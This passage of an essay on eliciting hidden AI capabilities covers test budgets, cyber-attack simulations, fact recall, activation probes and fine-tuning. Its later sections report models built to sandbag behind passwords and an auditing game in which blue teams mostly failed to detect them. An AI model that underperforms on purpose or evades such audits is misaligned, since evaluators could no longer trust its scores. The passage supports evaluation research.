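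ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. Someone with only these Standard results could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the models were unable to learn new games. OpenAI's experiment suggests that forgetting caused some of the failure, but it can't have been the whole problem, since Sol still scored only 38.3% with its memory intact.

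Tools make it harder to tell how much of a score comes from the model itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human players could not run code. It leaves tools off by default.

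That is fair in a contest between models and people, but a test for dangerous capabilities does not need to be fair in this way, because an attacker will use a debugger if it helps.

### Two solved problems, or five

As of November 2026, ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run on the private games at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than that, so strictly enforcing the cap would have ended every one of them early.

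The effect of a spending limit is easier to see in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five models 68 conjectures from the problems that Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

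Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the harness. Counting every attempt, it solved five.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

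All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI maintains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Astra's score is still 3%, because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. That is the right score for comparing models, but Astra can solve problem 571, and the benchmark run gave no sign of that.

Astra disproved problem 1 during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the result in the official score because its corrected cost, $405, was over budget. The harness had undercounted spending because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so it used Sol's, which were about half as high. When the meter reached $300, Astra had actually spent between $545 and $572.

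The faulty meter may also have affected how Astra paced itself. Astra could check its remaining budget, but when it had actually spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 left.

The larger budgets don't explain all of the additional solutions. The successful attempt at problem 548 cost $363, while the failed one in the benchmark run had already used more than $540. Another try helped there, or perhaps a change in the harness did. Only problem 571 cost more to solve than the benchmark run had actually allowed.

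Astra solved none of the other 63 conjectures. Most of them received between two and five attempts, 172 in total. By the zero-success formula, three failures in a row only put an upper bound of 63% on the success rate.

The requirement to use Lean may also hide mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that was missing from the Lean library. On this benchmark, a model could find a correct argument and then run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

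By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. These solutions don't count towards Astra's score or show what Astra could do with more money. But they rule out the possibility that Astra failed on those conjectures because nobody could have solved them.

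### When the tokens run out

In a joint study, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tests with unusually large budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

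Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. A tester who keeps raising the budget until the score stops improving could be testing for a long time.

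Older models gained less from large budgets, and AISI notes that results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggest that larger budgets may not keep improving performance on some software engineering tasks.

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps per run. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens. The average was still rising at that limit, so 22 steps is the model's score for that budget, and AISI expects it to get further with more tokens.

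A run of that length costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so a serious attacker could afford many. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which probably makes it easier to attack than a well-protected company.

AISI sometimes keeps the budget low on purpose. It tracks progress over time by estimating how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete reliably. For these estimates, it allows only 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says these limits understate what models can do. Without the token cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the task length.

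With the cap in place, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

A large budget still doesn't explain why a model fails. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview could not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer checkpoint later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. (A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights during training, so this improvement can't be credited to the budget.)

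Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the token limit is very low, because very short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for a tester to use, and the cost at that limit gives an idea of what an attacker would have to pay. On the Erdős problems, Astra's cost per success was roughly $10,000.

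### Whether to test what users get

OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on evaluations with the same memory settings as ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, because those best match real use. This seems right for a customer choosing a model. Evaluators should also match real use when testing the claim that members of the public cannot get a certain kind of help from a product. For Fable 5.1, that means testing with its filters on, because testing a helpful-only model would make the product look more dangerous than it is.

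Matching the test setup to the product can raise or lower a score. It raised Sol's score on the puzzle games because OpenAI's products have better memory than the official harness had. It would lower Fable's score on hacking because the product has filters. So a score from a setup that matches the product doesn't show what the weights can do.

A test with the filters on also can't show that the model lacks a capability when people reach the weights by another route. Someone who stole Fable's weights could run the model without the filters. Anthropic's vetted customers already use the same weights with fewer restrictions, and the company has said that it hopes to narrow the filters for everyone. To assess what these people could do with the model, or what it might do on its own, it is better to test a helpful-only model with the filters off, good tools and a large compute budget.

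Anthropic chooses between Mythos and Fable depending on whether a test concerns underlying capability or the experience of ordinary users, and states which one it used. This works as long as readers remember which one each score came from.

"The product" can mean more than one access point. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and runs on Mythos 5.1. An evaluator who tested only Fable 5.1 would miss that access point.

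## Knowledge that some questions and internal signals reveal and others miss

A model can fail a question about information stored in its weights, even with its filters off, good tools and a large budget. It may get the same fact right when answering one question and wrong when answering another, or get it right only after reasoning in writing. Researchers have measured this most carefully with short factual questions, which have one right answer and require no tools.

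### Ten questions about one fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. One is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Each fact comes with ten questions. Two imitate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. In one, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and has to continue it. The other provides nearly the same text and then asks for the bassist's name.

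Four more questions include no article. Two ask for the bassist, one in formal wording and one in casual wording. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with the three others. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

Thirteen models each answered every question eight times with reasoning, which this paper calls "thinking", and eight times without. The two definitions below use g(q), the share of gradable answers to question q that are correct.

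A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the article.

A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the article.

The test for encoding always has thinking off, to keep out answers that the model deduces. Knowledge is tested both ways, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | What the model does with the Love and Money fact | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
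|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names Paterson after the article text and answers all four questions without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Names Paterson after the article text but answers all four questions only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Names Paterson after the article text but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
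| Encoding failure | Cannot name Paterson after the article text and fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Cannot name Paterson after the article text but answers all four questions with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking, they fail to recall 26–34% of them. (The paper also gives this range as 25–33%, but its table fits 26–34%.) In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but do not directly know, and less than 20% of the facts that they do not encode.

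Increasing a model's size improves storage more than recall. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, encoding failures (facts the model has not stored) fall from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures (facts it has stored but cannot reliably retrieve) rise from 13% to 32%.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, because a model needs only one correct answer to count as encoding a fact but must answer every question correctly to count as knowing it. GPT-5 answers both forward questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, but answers all four forward and reverse questions correctly for about 65%. So for roughly half of the facts that GPT-5 encodes but does not directly know, it fails only on the reverse questions.

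The knowledge figures are closer to what a user would get, though the encoding figures are better evidence about what the weights contain. Someone who wants a particular fact needs only one question that works, which seems to favour the looser definition. But a person who can paste in the article up to the missing name probably has the rest of the article too.

WikiProfile cannot show that a model's weights lack a fact. Calderon and colleagues concede that the model may have stored some of the facts they class as "inference without encoding", even though their two encoding questions did not detect them. The same could be true of some encoding failures.

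### Asking in reverse

The reversed questions test a weakness known as the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to answer questions that start from B. A common interpretation is that training stores the link in only one direction.

WikiProfile offers some evidence against that. GPT-5 answered the reversed questions correctly for 74% of the facts it encodes, nine points below its result on the forward questions. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reversed questions. In multiple choice, however, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only when they have to produce the answer themselves.

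Multiple choice can be easier for reasons unrelated to memory, though. The options for the reversed question about Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions former members of Friends Again, so a model can rule out that option without knowing anything about Paterson. If the wrong options tend to be easier to rule out in reversed questions than in forward ones, that could explain part of the result. But thinking also shrinks GPT-5's gap, from nine points to two, on questions that have no options.

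Gemini 3 Pro also encodes most obscure facts but has more trouble recalling them than popular ones. It encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. Dangerous technical details are presumably nearer the obscure end, so a quick quiz that doesn't let a model think first would probably understate what it has stored about them, though WikiProfile contains only encyclopedia facts and doesn't test this.

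Casual wording worked as well as formal wording. In 104 statistical comparisons, none of the differences was significant. (Angell's team found that rewrites could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, but they were studying rare answers that safety training suppresses. A comparison of averages can also miss individual facts that one wording brings out and the other does not.)

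### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

Naming a bassist takes no reasoning, so it is odd that thinking helps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the eight answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model deduce the answer: Oasis formed in Manchester, and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, so Oasis may well have played their first gig there. Or it might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

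The GPT-5 and Gemini models gave correct answers more consistently with thinking on, so luck is a poor explanation for their results. The Gemma 3 models from 4B upwards became less consistent, but they had no special training for thinking and were only instructed to reason step by step. Thinking helped mainly with encoded facts, which suggests that the models were retrieving answers rather than deducing them. This isn't conclusive, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

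In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied the effect with repeated sampling. They used three models that let the user switch reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 2,000 factual questions up to 100 times in each mode, and the researchers compared pass@k between the two modes.

The gap between the model with reasoning and the model without it persisted, and often widened, as k, the number of attempts, grew. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, the model without it should have caught up. On SimpleQA-Verified, one of the two question sets, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k. The paper calls the additional answers "effectively unreachable" without reasoning. That is a little strong for 100 samples, because 100 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of almost 3%.

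The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with having reasoning off, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The model can evidently use the extra tokens for computation that does not show in the text. But filler never fully matched real reasoning, and on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

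The content of the reasoning matters too. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when the prompt instead contained meaningless text of a similar length. Across the questions, supplying these facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning.

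Models sometimes recall false facts while reasoning, and these make a correct answer less likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false statement. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. An expert who can supply correct background might therefore get a fact out of a model that a novice could not.

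When a paper leaves out whether reasoning was on, readers can't tell whether a model that failed a question, even one about a simple fact, would still have failed with that setting changed.

### Right answers that the model never writes

All these experiments used only the text that models write. Someone with white-box access can also look for the fact in the activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internal signals can identify right answers better than its outputs do.

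Their measure starts from a list of possible answers to one question. A scoring method S gives each answer a number, and K is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right one gets the higher number:

K = (pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B strongly favours "BMW". The table shows three ways of scoring six possible answers.

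| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | Probability that the model judges it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
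| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. For the second score, the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct. This gives 5/8, with a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counted as a miss. Both scores are external because they use only the model's output probabilities. The probe's score is internal, and it ranks all eight pairs correctly.

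The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but its scores are low. Each score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and both right answers score below 0.5. With 0.5 as the cutoff, the probe would classify all six answers as wrong.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if the model had not written it. Their probe was a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. They trained it on other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong one so that it would learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rather than easy questions from hard ones.

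On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best external score's. For example, if the external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, and there was also a gap for the third model, Mistral-7B. All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the researchers asked them to answer directly, so the gap in current models could be quite different.

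In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 samples. The share falls to 7.2% if it includes only questions where the model never wrote a right answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. A tester who saw only the text would rightly conclude that the model almost never answers these questions correctly at that access point. It would be a mistake to conclude further that the weights hold nothing about the answer, provided that the probe was reading the model's knowledge.

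### Whether the probe does some of the work

Researchers also apply probes to models that have gone through unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) and use them to look for sandbagging. A probe's success in these tests can be misleading, because the probe is itself a trained model and can learn to do something that the larger model does not.

Suppose the model's activations in the earlier addition example contain both 23 and 34, but the model never adds them. Addition is a linear operation, so a linear probe could learn it from labelled examples and output 57. The tester would then credit the model with a sum that the probe computed.

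This is less of a worry with facts, because nobody can calculate who makes a bus or who married whom. *Inside-Out* also kept the test facts out of the probe's training data. But a probe could still learn general rules about which answers look plausible. In the Volvo example, a rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right without any knowledge of buses. That rule would presumably do worse on record labels.

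*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the second often exceeded 90% accuracy, so the activations contained information about both the correct answer and the model's choice. However, some of the first probe's advantage over the model may come from its training on labelled correct answers.

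A useful check is to train a second probe on a different model's activations, as *Masked by Consensus* (2026) does. If this probe predicts which questions the original model will answer correctly, and is as accurate as a probe trained on the original model's own activations, both have probably picked up how hard the questions are rather than anything that only the original model knows.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness at least as well as a probe. They therefore built a test in which the model had to answer only YES or NO. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed logically from a set of premises. The model answered YES every time, although only half of the conclusions followed.

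A linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 on logical structures absent from its training data. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Word overlap alone gave an AUC of only 0.76, and the signal was weak in the first few layers of the network. Together, these results suggest that the model had computed whether the conclusions were valid and the probe only detected the result.

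But the model's output probabilities contained most of the same information. The model preferred YES to NO even for invalid conclusions, but the preference was stronger for valid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81% when the researchers moved the cut-off between YES and NO, and to 82% when they instead put four worked examples in the prompt. So an evaluator could have found the ability from the output probabilities with grey-box access, or by using a better prompt with only black-box access.

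Villuri and colleagues use such comparisons to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than guesses. If its output probabilities still rank the options well, a new cut-off or a few examples should fix the answers. If only a probe ranks them well, the model has computed the answer but its outputs don't reflect it, and those fixes should fail. If neither ranks them well, a linear probe has nothing to recover.

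Another badly placed cut-off can't explain the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the ranking, and moving a cut-off doesn't change the ranking. The score from asking the model to judge each answer also compares the probabilities of two possible outputs, much like YES and NO, yet the probe still beat it for all three models.

The two studies differ more in how much the probe added. In the logic task, the probe's AUC was 0.08 higher than that of the output probabilities for the smallest Qwen3 model, but only 0.01 higher for the one with 8 billion weights. Gemma-2-9B is about as large as that second model but had the widest gap in *Inside-Out*. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a tester misses without the activations, and the task and the model seem to matter too.

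### Recognising an answer without producing it

Even if the probe reads genuine knowledge, the model may not be able to answer the question. *Inside-Out* tested this by letting the probe choose the final answer. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 21.2% when the model wrote one answer, taking the most likely word fragment at each step. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe chose from the 1,000 samples, and reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the reference answer to the list, which requires already knowing the answer.

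In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. When the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made the answers worse.

Supplying the first token also gives the model a clue, since an answer that begins with "Volvo" is unlikely to be BMW. To control for this, the researchers compared correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same answer type that had been equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, which suggests some recognition of the right answer. But searching through possible first characters without using the correct answer gained little, because the models ranked their own wrong beginnings above the correct ones.

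Recognizing the right answer can be enough when there are few possibilities. If a task requires one of 20 known solvents, someone with access to the model's weights could score all 20 with a probe and try the highest-scoring one first. The model, probe and list together have their own success rate, even if the model alone would never name the right solvent. This method is less practical for identifying a person's spouse, because the list would run to billions of names.

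Calderon and colleagues suggest another interpretation of the *Inside-Out* result. Knowledge that seems accessible only through the activations may be knowledge that needs the right context, in which case a better prompt could bring it out. (Three people worked on both papers, so this is partly a second look at their own finding.)

The design of *Inside-Out* does not rule this out. The researchers asked each question in one wording, did not optimise the prompt, and told the models to give only the answer. *Thinking to Recall* later used questions about the same four kinds of relation and found that reasoning brought out answers that 100 samples without it had missed. However, both it and WikiProfile used different models from those in *Inside-Out*. A direct test would give Gemma 2 9B an encyclopedia paragraph about the Volvo B58 that stops just before the maker's name. If the model completed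 it correctly, a probe would no longer be the only way to find that fact.

A positive probe result is therefore a good reason to keep trying to draw out the knowledge with prompts, examples and reasoning. Until one of those attempts works, it is weaker evidence about what a user can get from the model.

### From single facts to long tasks

Most dangerous tasks require many facts in the right order, so thinking could make a much larger difference on a long task than on a single question. Suppose a task needs ten facts, all of which GPT-5 encodes. At its WikiProfile rates, it would recall each one with a probability of about 65% without thinking and 87% with it. If recall of each fact were independent of the others, the chance of recalling all ten would be about 1% without thinking and 25% with it.

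This is only a rough picture. WikiProfile's definition of knowledge is strict, and a model with tools can look up a missing fact or learn from an error message. But a model could also recall all ten facts and still not know how to use them. Calderon and colleagues limit their claims to facts that take a single step to retrieve.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts it otherwise couldn't, but this result may not carry over to programming either. According to *Thinking to Recall*, earlier studies of mathematics and code usually found that training a model to reason helps when it has a few attempts but not when it has many. In those fields, the training seems mostly to have made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. These findings don't directly conflict with those of *Thinking to Recall*, because the earlier studies compared models before and after training,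 whereas *Thinking to Recall* switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

Probes are also limited on long tasks. Villuri and colleagues described the moves of an ant on a grid and asked the model whether a stated final position was correct. On short paths, a probe had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output probabilities. On longer paths, the AUCs were 0.58 and 0.54, so neither method detected much. These low scores show only that the model had not worked out the position by the time it had to answer. It might solve the same problem if it could write down the position after each move.

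A probe can read only what the model has computed so far. In AISI's 32-step network attack, the model works out much of the attack as it writes text and runs commands. Before the first command, its activations may not contain a finished plan for a probe to find, even if the model would go on to take over the network.

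## Training a model to find out what it is withholding

When a probe or a stray good answer suggests that a model can do more than its test score shows, the tester can fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the task done well and repeat the test. If the score jumps, the trained copy can do the task, and the tester doesn't need to know what held the original back. This takes less guesswork than rewriting the prompt, because each new prompt is a guess about what is getting in the way.

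A score that stays flat is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to reach it. To learn how often training misses an ability, researchers need models that they know to have one, and few such cases turn up by themselves. (One that did: some older models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.)

### Models with a known hidden ability

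In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained experimental models to withhold an ability. A password-locked model shows the ability only when the prompt contains a set phrase, the password. Without the password, it performs like a much weaker model.

Researchers test the model with and without the password, and the difference between the two scores measures the hidden ability. They then try to bring the ability out without the password and see how much of the gap they can close. If a model solves 20% of problems without the password and 60% with it, a method that gets it to 50% has closed three quarters of the gap.

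Greenblatt and colleagues trained open models with about 7 billion weights to hide their ability on programming problems, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and critiques of faulty code. When a task called for a long answer, training the model many times on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise than a page of code.

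Training a model on demonstrations from one locked subject often restored its abilities in others, even when each ability had its own password. Demonstrations from subjects outside the locked set did not help much.

Critiques of faulty code were the exception. Training on reference critiques left the models well short of their scores with the password, however many critiques the training included. When the demonstrations came from a model whose style the locked model could easily copy, training closed nearly all of the gap. Correct demonstrations can therefore fail to fully recover a capability if their style is hard for the model to copy.

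These results are encouraging for using fine-tuning as a test, but password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. An ability hidden by accident could depend on the context in more complicated ways than whether a phrase is present. In a small experiment with toy models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to undo as one added afterwards, though the number was still small.

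The method also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools. A password shows only what a prompt could have brought out of the model, so a model could go through the whole procedure and still do much better once someone gives it a debugger.

### Poor demonstrations and bare rewards

Evaluators would most like to rule out the ability to do tasks that no person can do yet. Good demonstrations of such tasks are hard to find, unlike demonstrations of school mathematics.

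One substitute is a demonstration from a weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, many of which were wrong. The locked models then did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they had with the password, and more demonstrations didn't make up the difference. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test, since the earlier model may have limited what the training could bring out.

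Another substitute is to reward the model for correct answers without showing it any. In each round of the simplest version, the model writes 640 solutions, a checker marks each right or wrong, and the model trains on 64 of the best. Fifty rounds, or 32,000 solutions in all, recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on critiques.

The training worked much less well on mathematics. Without the password, the model hardly ever wrote a correct solution, so the checker had very little to reward. A model whose visible answers were random text never improved. A model that writes a correct solution once in 100,000 attempts has about a 73% chance of earning no reward in all 32,000 attempts.

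Models trained on both middling demonstrations and rewards often reached a high score in fewer steps than models trained on rewards alone. Presumably the demonstrations improved the models' answers enough for some of them to earn a reward from the checker.

A tester who can train the model only with rewards therefore needs to report how often it succeeded before training. If it never did, there were no successes to reward, and a flat score after training adds little evidence beyond the original failure.

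### Five models and 240 hours

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an outside evaluator who receives a model and a set of scores has to decide whether to believe the scores without knowing whether the model is locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged this situation at the UK's AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

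A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had nothing hidden, although two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five tests. The tests ranged from science questions to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses ordinary computing tools to find a hidden string of text.

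The blue team first had 160 person-hours, during which it could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes but not train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours, with training allowed. The table gives the team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on a wide range of tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
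| Oak | Underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

That is one model out of five without training and two out of five with it. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. (The probabilities are probably exaggerated. To win, the team had to put every sandbagger at 90% or more and every benign model at 50% or less, which would explain the two 49s.)

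Without training, nearly every method the team tried gave misleading results. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on the science questions as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew seemed to be withholding ability because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, but that is normal behavior for the small model underneath the padding. The team also tested many instructions, including Bible verses, to see which models would suddenly improve, and benign models sometimes improved more than Cedar did. In its report, the team named Cedar as the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

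The probes did better. A probe trained to recognise deception gave Cedar high scores across many tests. But the team wasn't sure what the probes were reading, partly because double negatives set them off as well, and it gave them little weight. (According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes for deception behave differently from model to model and have trouble with kinds of deception they were not trained on.)

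The team changed its mind about Cedar after training it. For each test, the team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. On every test where the team tried this, training on a single transcript raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password.

The team had correctly suspected Oak of underperforming on the capture-the-flag exercises, after a change of prompt raised its score by 8 points. The team then ran out of time to prepare a capture-the-flag demonstration, so it trained Oak on general reasoning and programming instead. Oak's score on the exercises did not improve, and the team wrongly concluded that Oak was not underperforming. When the researchers later trained Oak on one capture-the-flag demonstration, its score rose by about 35 points.

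Training on a different task did work on Cedar. Training it on one transcript about a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. The models seem to have responded differently because of how widely each underperformed. If a model underperforms on everything, training on almost any task may help, but if it underperforms on only one task, the tester has to train on that task and so must already know which ability to suspect.

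The team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but no scores improved and most fell. This matters for tests that use a helpful-only model, because removing refusals from Cedar or Oak would not have corrected their underperformance.

### Why recovery is not detection

Benign models also improved with training, which made it harder for the blue team to identify the sandbagging ones. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on the science questions after training on one demonstration, and the team continued to accuse it. The small reference model, which the team knew to be benign, gained 10 points on one of the reasoning tests. Picking the best stage of training also inflates every gain somewhat by chance, whether or not the model was hiding anything.

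An ordinary model can score below its ability because it handles the test's answer format badly or doesn't work through problems in the way the test rewards. Training on a demonstration raises the score in the same way whether the model was locked or had one of these problems.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to find it. They recommend that developers train the model on demonstrations of the task they are testing and rely on the resulting score. Developers who only want to know how capable a model is don't need to know why its first score was low. They do need to know this to tell whether the model is deceiving them, and training alone won't settle that question.

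The evidence comes from one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. In the practice round, where the red team tried less hard, the blue team accused no benign models and caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading its transcripts. A different red team might also have produced quite different numbers.

### Changing activations instead of weights

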